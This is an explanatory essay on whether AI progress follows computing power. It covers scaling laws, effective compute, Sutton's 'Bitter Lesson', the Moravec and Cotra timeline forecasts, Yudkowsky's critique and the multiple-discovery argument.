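# Does AI progress follow computing power? The bitter lesson and the argument that advanced AI is inevitable

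## What it means to call AI progress inevitable

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers (billions or more in the largest). Developers build them by running large amounts of computation on large amounts of data. The computation used has grown fairly steadily. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimated that the amount used for each new notable model grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024. Models became far more capable over the same period, but people disagree about how closely capability follows computation.

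Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The compute view is that AI capability depends on compute and the money that buys it, and hardly at all on particular inventors, network designs or company decisions. Its best-known statement is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The contingency view is that particular ideas, people, machines or decisions have changed the course of AI and still can. People who hold the compute view often add that advanced AI is inevitable, a word that can mean several things.

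### Four claims

Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may be making any of these claims, in rising order of strength:

1. Advanced AI arrives at some time.
2. It arrives at about a fixed date.
3. It takes about the same form, whoever builds it.
4. It has about the same outcome for the world.

The first claim is modest. Only a permanent obstacle, such as a technical barrier or a worldwide ban that never lapsed, would make it false. Someone can accept it and still think that advanced AI could as easily have come in 2130 as in 2030, and many people who see AI progress as contingent do accept it.

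Judging the second claim requires defining "advanced AI" and stating how much delay the claim allows. The term has no agreed definition, though a common choice is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A delay of one year is short compared with the seventy-odd years people have worked on AI, but long for a government trying to pass a law before the systems appear.

Form covers what kind of system arrives and how it learned. The leading systems of 2026 are networks that first learn to predict text, but there were rival approaches. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 system for the board game Go, learned by playing, and most of its training compute went into simulated games. It used so much compute that Epoch AI leaves it out of some trend estimates as an outlier. If advanced AI had grown out of systems like AlphaGo Zero, its form would have been different even if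 it had arrived on the same date. Outcome is a separate matter, which covers who controls the systems, who gains from them, and whether people stay in charge.

Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the next, and the claims are not in strict logical order either. For example, a person could believe that the form of advanced AI is fixed, because every path of development leads to a network that predicts text, but that its date is not, because governments could delay it by a decade by restricting chips.

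### The counterfactual test

One way to separate the claims is to imagine the history of AI without a particular person, idea or decision, and ask how much the date, the form or the outcome would have changed, given how everyone else would plausibly have reacted. The change in date is the counterfactual delay, or how much later a given capability would have arrived.

A decision that barely changes when an advance happens may still change the outcome a great deal. If one company had decided against a large training run, the advance might have come two months later, and a different company or country might have got there first.

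Nobody can rerun history, so the test rests on inference. Epoch AI notes that records of existing models do not show, for example, how OpenAI's GPT-4 would have performed at ten times the scale with the techniques of its day. Researchers can get closer to an answer by training old and new designs side by side. The test is also limited because it removes only one thing at a time. Even if any one of ten laboratories could vanish without moving the date, removing all ten might still move it. But a single government decision may bind all ten, so removing that decision could affect them all.

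### Training, compute and loss

Developers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3×10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 2×10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

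Most of what a language model can do starts in pretraining. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a general predictor of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other techniques mostly use the intelligence this simple process produces (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

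Post-training then adapts the predictor to perform tasks. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes this as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things.

Researchers usually judge pretraining by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average, across all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it equals 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing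 among four equally likely tokens. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Loss therefore reflects only part of what makes a finished system capable.

### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers describe the pattern with a fitted formula, a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version with three terms. The first is a floor. The second shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it sees more training data. Training compute is roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. With the best possible split, the two shrinking terms combine into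 one:

L − E = A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the floor, the loss that no model can remove because text is never perfectly predictable. Estimates of E for common web datasets run from about 1.7 to 2.0.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to small transformers, the network design used in nearly all current language models, and found E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. Under this fit, increasing a training run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP lowers the loss from about 4.70 to 4.16, and the perplexity from about 110 to 64. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by 19%, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute.

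Progress along the curve is therefore predictable and expensive. Steady improvement requires developers to multiply the compute they buy year after year, and they have done so.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Better methods and better data also lower the loss. To compare them with extra compute, researchers convert them into it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the conversion in four steps:

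1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, with the improvement, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one with five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

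The same conversion works for post-training. Toolformer was a fairly small language model whose developers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This extra training took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On tests of facts and arithmetic, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken an estimated 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues equate the gain on those tests to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. They also warn against reading too much into such a number. Training with 20 times the compute would have improved nearly all of the model's abilities, not just the arithmetic that a calculator helps with.

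Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gains from all improvements so far. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods 30 times as efficient as an older baseline has an effective compute of 3×10²⁶ FLOP relative to that baseline. Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability. In the simplest case, given in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), each year's methods need half as much compute as the previous year's, so effective compute doubles every year without any new chips. Many researchers call software progress "algorithmic progress", though Epoch AI suspects that this is a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better data.

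The conversion does not always hold. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model reaches a known level of capability with very little computing power, but as Epoch AI points out, distillation does not let the largest training runs reach higher capability than before.

### How long a missing improvement delays progress

Of the four claims, the one about the date allows a simple calculation. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor g every year, and a certain capability appears once effective compute reaches a certain level. Now remove an improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of M. Effective compute is M times lower than it would have been at every later moment, and it has to grow by an extra factor of M to reach the same level. Growing by that factor takes t years, where g^t = M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the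 delay:

t = ln M / ln g

The factor g is the yearly growth of compute multiplied by the yearly growth from software. Epoch AI's long-run estimate for compute is 4.1 times a year. For software, this example uses 3 as an illustration. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to growth of 2.8 times a year, although other estimates range very widely. With these figures, g is 4.1 × 3 = 12.3, and losing a tenfold improvement delays progress by ln 10 / ln 12.3 = 0.92 years, or about 11 months. Compute for the leading language models has grown faster than the long-run average, at 5 times a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which would make the delay about 10 months.

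| Gain from the missing improvement | Delay if software keeps improving threefold a year (g = 12.3) | Delay if software stands still (g = 4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 20 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 39 months |
| 1,000 times | 33 months | 59 months |

The delay from missing an idea grows only with the logarithm of the gain, so missing a hundredfold gain causes twice the delay of missing a tenfold one. This is much of the compute view's appeal. But the delays are short only when growth is fast, and part of that growth comes from other people's ideas. If enough of those ideas were missing too, the longer delays in the right-hand column would apply.

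The table's most important assumption is that nobody ever finds a substitute for the missing discovery. In reality somebody might, and the formula would then overstate the delay. If somebody makes the same discovery six months later, no milestone slips by more than six months, and milestones due after the rediscovery arrive on time. A partial substitute also shortens the delay. If a fivefold improvement replaces the missing tenfold one, the remaining gap is twofold, or about three months.

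It also assumes that everything else keeps its pace, which could cause an error in the other direction. Investors pay for more compute partly because the last models were good. Suppose the loss of a tenfold improvement discouraged them, so that compute grew 3 times a year instead of 4.1. Then g would drop to 9, and a milestone that would have come after five years would slip by 21 months, while one that would have come after ten years would slip by about 30. The second delay is longer because the slower growth continues. The one-off loss alone would delay both milestones by the same amount.

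The pace of progress has also varied. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. If effective compute is now growing faster too, the lack of an improvement of a given size delays progress by less time than it used to.

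The formula treats M as a fixed number that multiplies with every other gain. But some gains may grow with the scale of training, in which case M changes over time. Gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design for text that it replaced, all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9, while multiplying the separately measured gains predicts 21.7. In the formula, that is the difference between 10 months and 15. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T, so swapping out parts one by one exaggerates what each part contributed.

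If the older method levels off below the capability in question, no amount of extra compute closes the gap, so no value of M works and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Without the new idea that overcomes this limit, or a substitute for it, the capability would never be reached, and even the first claim, that advanced AI arrives at all, would be false.

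## The case that computing power drives progress

The view that computing power drives AI progress grew out of advice to AI researchers about how to spend their time. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation work best in the end. People now cite the essay for much bigger claims than that.

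### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the best-known part of this trend. Researchers tend to plan a project as if they will always have about as much computation as they have now. If so, the best way to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the problem. For example, adding rules about good pawn structure makes a chess program play better right away. But soon after the project ends, far more computation is available, and a program full of hand-written rules improves little with it.

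Search and learning are the only two methods that Sutton thinks can use any amount of extra computation. A program that searches tries out many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and picks the best. A program that learns adjusts itself to data or to the results of its own actions.

He adds that built-in knowledge can hold a field back. Working on it takes time away from general methods, researchers grow attached to their approach, and it complicates programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use. So built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and it eventually hinders progress, until somebody succeeds with the opposite approach. The lesson is bitter because researchers learn it when brute computation outperforms methods built on their own understanding of the problem.

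Sutton gives four examples, starting with chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but this work didn't matter once others applied search on a large scale. It also helped that programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

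Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical methods won, and neural networks later beat them using less built-in knowledge and more computation. Neural networks also replaced early computer vision programs, which searched for edges or simple solid shapes, or used hand-designed methods to describe distinctive points in an image.

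Computer vision supports Sutton's argument less clearly than his other examples do. He grants that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution builds in the human knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the picture, so the winning method had some built-in knowledge, though less than its rivals.

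Deep Blue relied on expert knowledge of chess as well as computing power. In notes on "The Bitter Lesson", the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that it examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from that knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn, if that pawn might soon capture another. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen says he is only guessing, but he thinks Deep Blue would have easily beaten a 1997 version of AlphaZero, the later program that learned chess from only the rules and games against itself.

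He also asks why the lesson should cover only the problems Sutton picked. Factoring whole numbers is a computational problem too, and better algorithms, which people found by understanding the mathematics, have contributed far more to progress on it than faster chips. Some physics simulations are close to hopeless for a neural network unless its designers build in the symmetries of the theory. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to write down as mathematics. That seems right, since the lesson works well for face recognition, and nobody can write down how they recognise a face. By that standard, the lesson would also cover most of what people want from advanced AI.

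### From methods to dates

Suppose Sutton is right about which methods win. It does not follow that computing power sets the date of advanced AI, or that its inventors are interchangeable. For that, several other things have to be true:

1. Compute keeps growing at a rate that the decisions of particular companies and governments hardly change.
2. Advanced AI takes a definite amount of compute, which forecasters can estimate in advance.
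3. Once there is enough compute, somebody soon finds a method that can use it.
4. Several people are in a position to find that method, or several different methods would do.

Sutton does not argue for most of this, because his argument does not depend on it. He takes falling prices for granted and does not estimate how much compute is enough. His only comment on discovery is that speech recognition improved once computation was plentiful and researchers had found a good way to use it. He does not discuss how long finding it took or who else might have done it. Nielsen similarly objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100. A researcher can accept the whole essay and still not know whether to rely on computation for the next decade.

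Game-playing programs give some idea of how long a method may have to wait for enough computing power. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned by playing itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo came more than twenty years later, and Sutton described it in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* as in some sense merely a scaled-up version of the same process. That fits the view that computing power drives progress, since the idea existed long before the hardware to scale it up. But Sutton added that AlphaGo also needed an innovation in how it searched.

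Sutton's argument also relies on the falling price of computation, which accounts for only a small part of the recent growth in compute. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, and thought this had roughly held. That is growth of 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI's figure for growth in the compute used in notable training runs is 4.1 times a year, so the remaining factor of about 3.1 has to come from bigger budgets and longer runs. Moore's law makes computation cheaper for every researcher whatever they do, but developers choose how much to spend. Anyone who thinks the growth was inevitable has to explain why developers were bound to spend the money.

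### Sutton on language models

Language models look like the bitter lesson's greatest success, and many people have used the essay to justify building bigger ones, but Sutton has doubts. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models clearly use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects them to be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, by trying things and seeing what works, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

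Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into the approach they know.

Developers have done roughly what Patel described by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the results keep improving. Patel's example was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to calculation than to learning how the world works. The results so far support Patel's view that the combination works, though something else might work better. Their disagreement is still awkward for the compute view, because two people who both accept the bitter lesson cannot agree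 on whether today's leading technology is an example of it. The lesson is therefore not much help in predicting the form of advanced AI.

In the same interview, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. He believes that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, but for reasons unrelated to the price of chips. He argues that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time. He gives no date for this in his argument, and he says the outcome could be good or bad.

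### What scaling laws added

According to the bitter lesson, more compute leads to better AI in the long run. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, quantified how much improvement to expect from the next training run. They trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves as compute, model size and data grew, with some trends spanning more than seven powers of ten. Within a wide range, the depth and width of the network made little difference. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little data. Loss still fell along smooth curves, and a given amount of compute could reduce it further than the earlier work implied.

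These results let a developer estimate how well a large training run would do before paying for it. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses and extends it to the size of the planned run. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, predicting its final loss on some of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Investors rarely get such a forecast for a research project, and this one helps to explain the missing factor of 3.1. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Nielsen quotes, described how he thought this would work at OpenAI. The company lacked Google's money, so it bet that simple methods would keep improving with scale and set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Good results would bring in funding for more compute, which would bring better results. OpenAI created the subsidiary in 2019, before Kaplan and colleagues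 published the curves that supported its bet.

This loop is probably the best reason to think of investment as nearly automatic. It still depends on people, because a lower loss has to lead to products that customers want, and investors have to expect that to continue. If investors stopped expecting it, compute would grow more slowly, even though the scaling law would still hold.

Forecasters can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a model trained with a hundred times more compute, but nobody knows what loss a model needs before it can do most intellectual work. To predict when a model will reach that point, they have to estimate the compute required in some other way, and they have usually based that estimate on the human brain.

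### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on computer vision in the 1970s and came to think that AI researchers' computers were far too weak. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the existing machines were good enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. They were disagreeing over the compute view and the contingency view decades before the debate took on its present terms.

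Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reached his estimate in these steps:

1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second.
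3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
4. If prices kept falling as they had, a machine of that power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

He checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with about a thirtieth of that power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nothing else in the paper suggests that the fraction is a thirtieth rather than a third or a thousandth.

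Moravec's account of AI's slow early progress is stronger. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but he estimated that a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second throughout. Funding shrank and more groups shared it, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. In chess, by contrast, computer companies had lent programmers their best machines during the earlier decades, and the programs had kept improving. Chess has fixed rules and suits search unusually well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of computing power, but it fits the view that computing power drives progress.

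The hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. If one operation counts as one instruction, that is within a factor of about two of Moravec's target, 27 years after his forecast. He had some luck with the target, which he raised from 10¹² operations a second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. But exponential growth limits how much such errors change the forecast date. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error in the target moves the date by only ten years.

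But Moravec knew that a computer as powerful as a brain would not by itself be a mind. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some two decades after he expected hardware that powerful to become cheap. He also expected these machines to be robots, whereas the programs that came closest to general intelligence in the 2020s were text predictors in data centres, which his calculation gave no reason to expect.

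Moravec's estimate also covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to create one. He foresaw that large computers at a factory would train programs to be copied into many weaker machines, but his date did not account for the computing power that training would need. A machine running at his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4.

### Cotra's biological anchors

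Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost that the older forecasts had left out. She released her forecast for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) and explained the method at length in Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. To approximate its arrival date, she estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if people used copies of it everywhere.

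Cotra started by estimating the brain's computing power. A synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, fires about once a second, and her colleague Joe Carlsmith judged that each firing is equivalent to one to ten arithmetic operations. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, give or take a couple of powers of ten. Cotra settled on a transformative model that uses ten times that much computing power, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones, although such a model might need less than a person because it would not have to do everything a person does.

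The compute for training depends on how much data such a model needs and on what counts as one piece of data. A language model gets feedback after every word. A program that learns the video game StarCraft from wins and losses may get feedback only after ten minutes of play, and a model learning to do research might have to work for hours or days before anyone could judge the result. The longer the model has to act before it gets feedback, the more compute each piece of data takes. Cotra called this length of time the effective horizon length, and it was the main reason her estimates varied so much.

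She ended up with six estimates, or anchors:

- Three neural network anchors assume a model of about brain size with a short, medium or long horizon. They run from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.
- The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain does from birth to age 30, about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all human ancestors since the first animals with neurons.
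- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

Together, the anchors spanned about 22 powers of ten. Cotra combined them in a weighted average and gave the lifetime anchor little weight, because machine learning systems had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also gave less weight to any estimate that made transformative AI cheap, reasoning that if it cost a million dollars, somebody would have built it already. The weights were the most subjective part of the estimate and drew most of the criticism, though equal weights gave a similar median.

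On the supply side, she projected how much developers would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy and how fast methods would improve. For methods, she assumed the compute needed for a given result would halve every two and a half years, a gain of about 30% a year. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found a halving about every 16 months for image classifiers. She chose a slower rate because she expected faster progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. She wrote in her report that she had done "very little research" on this part.

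Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Two years later she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. The bigger reasons concerned how much compute was needed. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly develop whatever else was needed. Such a system would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, so it seemed more plausible that it could be trained with short horizons.

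Cotra's revision also shows that a brain-based threshold can give strange results. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to reach a given loss with less compute, which should bring advanced AI closer. But Cotra had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, and their result meant that a model of that size needed more data than she had assumed, so her estimate moved later. Several readers reasonably objected that finding a way to get the same performance with less compute cannot delay advanced AI.

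### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which presents his case as a dialogue with imaginary forecasters, starting with Moravec in 1988. He accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a program that can do whatever a person can, will come eventually, since brains prove that intelligence is possible and people keep working on the problem. But he denies that anyone can predict its arrival date by forecasting computing power. He points out that people foresaw nuclear weapons but did not foresee that they would arrive in 1945.

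The compute needed for AGI depends on how well people understand how to build it. The brain shows how much compute one design uses. A different design might need far more or far less, and nobody can say which until they know how to build it. New ideas can change the amount abruptly, so Yudkowsky also objected to treating better methods as steadily halving the compute needed every two or three years. At Cotra's rate, 15 years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 64. That would mean someone using the methods of 2006 could match anything deep learning achieved in 2021 with 64 times the compute, which is hard to believe.

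One reply is that the brain gives an upper limit on the compute needed. If nature's method is the best possible, developers will match it when they have as much compute as nature used, and if there are better methods, they will get there sooner. Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents from Open Philanthropy make a similar argument, that their estimate is a soft upper limit and new ideas can only bring the date forward. He was not persuaded that a distribution centred on 2050 was a good soft upper limit, and he expected AGI sooner.

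The ceiling argument also depends on whether nature's compute is counted over one human lifetime or over all of evolution. The lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 passed that in 2023, and by Epoch AI's estimate Grok 4 used about 500 times the anchor, yet the world economy has not begun to double every two and a half years. The lifetime figure leaves out most of the compute, because a baby starts with a learning method that took evolution a very long time to find. Including evolution's compute gives the evolution anchor, which is so large that it rules out very little.

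### How the forecasts have fared

Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on John Crox, who in 2025 had checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data and projections. The table gives growth per year. The 2.8 is Cotra's total divided by her software figure.

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption (2020) | Epoch AI's later figure |
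|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Software progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

She came fairly close on compute, even though she was predicting one of the largest investment booms in history before most of it had happened. Her compute estimate was too low partly because it left out the growing length of training runs. Her figure for software was far too low, and it accounted for about three quarters of her total error on a logarithmic scale, the scale that matters for dates.

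An error of that size changes the forecast date by years. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve powers of ten in effective compute. Closing that gap takes about 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and about 12 if it grows 10.7 times a year. Tom Davidson published the later version of the model in 2023, with a median of 2043. Crox put the corrected growth rates into that version and got 2030.

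Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was half right. Yudkowsky's forecast of a date well before 2050 now looks better than Cotra's, but the paradigm change that would have made her calculation useless has not come. Developers have improved AI mostly by doing more of what they were doing in 2020. The closest thing to a new paradigm was the move around 2024 to models that use much more computation on each answer, and Alexander does not think that change was big enough. He also credits the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had complained that Cotra's elaborate model really depended on one or two numbers, and that one of them, the software forecast, came from a single paper about image classifiers.

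Alexander is more generous about the anchors. Keeping only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, and he thinks this horizon looks about right because AI systems were by then doing tasks that take people hours. But his evidence is about how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon was how long a model must act in training before it gets feedback. Models that learned mainly by predicting one token at a time can now do tasks that take people several hours, which suggests that much long work did not need long-horizon training. This fits Cotra's 2022 revision better than her original weights.

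Events have already tested her inputs, but this doesn't settle whether her median was wrong. She was forecasting a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI, and some people still think a date around 2050 is reasonable for that.

Moravec's and Cotra's compute-based forecasts were good on hardware and poor on dates. Moravec was nearly right about the price of computation almost three decades ahead, and Cotra was not far off on the size of training runs. They had trouble estimating how much compute advanced AI would need and how fast that amount would fall. Cotra's anchors for the amount needed covered 22 powers of ten.

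Effective compute is the measure that has tracked progress best since 2020, but its success does not by itself support the compute view, because it includes better methods and data by definition. These improvements multiply effective compute by 3.0 a year, out of a total of 10.7, and so account for 46% of its growth on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster in 2020 who knew how much compute developers would buy, but assumed that methods and data would not improve, would have expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, about a third of the actual rate. Someone who holds the compute view can answer that methods also improve on a steady schedule, or that the improvements come from having more compute to experiment with. Either answer may be true, but both are claims about how research works and need evidence beyond the price of chips.

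## The case that inventions come when conditions are ready

Compute can set the date of advanced AI only if, once the compute exists, someone soon finds a method that can use it, and it matters little who does. The evidence that discovery works this way comes mostly from the history of other inventions. Two or more people have often made the same discovery independently. Sociologists call this a multiple discovery, or a multiple.

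### The technology tree

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of this view. Its writers, three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that whatever people choose now, humanity will end up with much the same technologies, reached in a similar order and by similar means. The claim is mainly about whether technologies arrive and what form they take, and it leaves some room for choices to affect when.

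The argument starts from the fact that technologies depend on one another. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Together these dependencies form a tree, which in their view people discover and do not design. They offer several cases in which inventors reached the same point on the tree together:

- Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, without knowing of each other's work.
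- Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.
- Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

Inventions do depend on earlier ones, but those dependencies set only the earliest date an invention could appear. The magazine Asterisk described a historical technology tree with more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links between them. An hourglass needs blown glass, which glassmakers in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The tree's creator doubts that anyone could use it to work out the next big technology.

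Modern inventions can be late too. Branwen's *Timing Technology* argues that people often foresee what is coming but rarely when. One of its examples is the virtual reality headset. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, said somebody could have built the company's headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

One response is to add more prerequisites. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, notes that an invention needs a market as well as the technical means. This is sensible, but each added condition makes the theory harder to test. If anything that was missing at the time counts as a prerequisite, every invention comes as soon as its prerequisites are in place, and the theory can't be used to predict anything.

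Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem in their AI example by naming the prerequisite, which is enough compute to train a model as good as GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that this much compute became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That lag is short, but the date at which the training became possible depends on how large a share of the world's chips one developer could have bought. A 100-day run of GPT-4's size takes about 23,000 A100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, if each runs at a third of its maximum speed of about 3×10¹⁴ operations a second.

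It is also a favourable case, because the main method, the transformer, had existed since 2017, before the compute was available. A case where the compute came before the method would be a harder test.

### Isolated societies

Barnett and colleagues also cite similarities between societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met the Aztecs, whose civilisation had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Both civilisations had irrigated farming, rectangular street grids, currency, the concept of zero and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues explain these similarities by arguing that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

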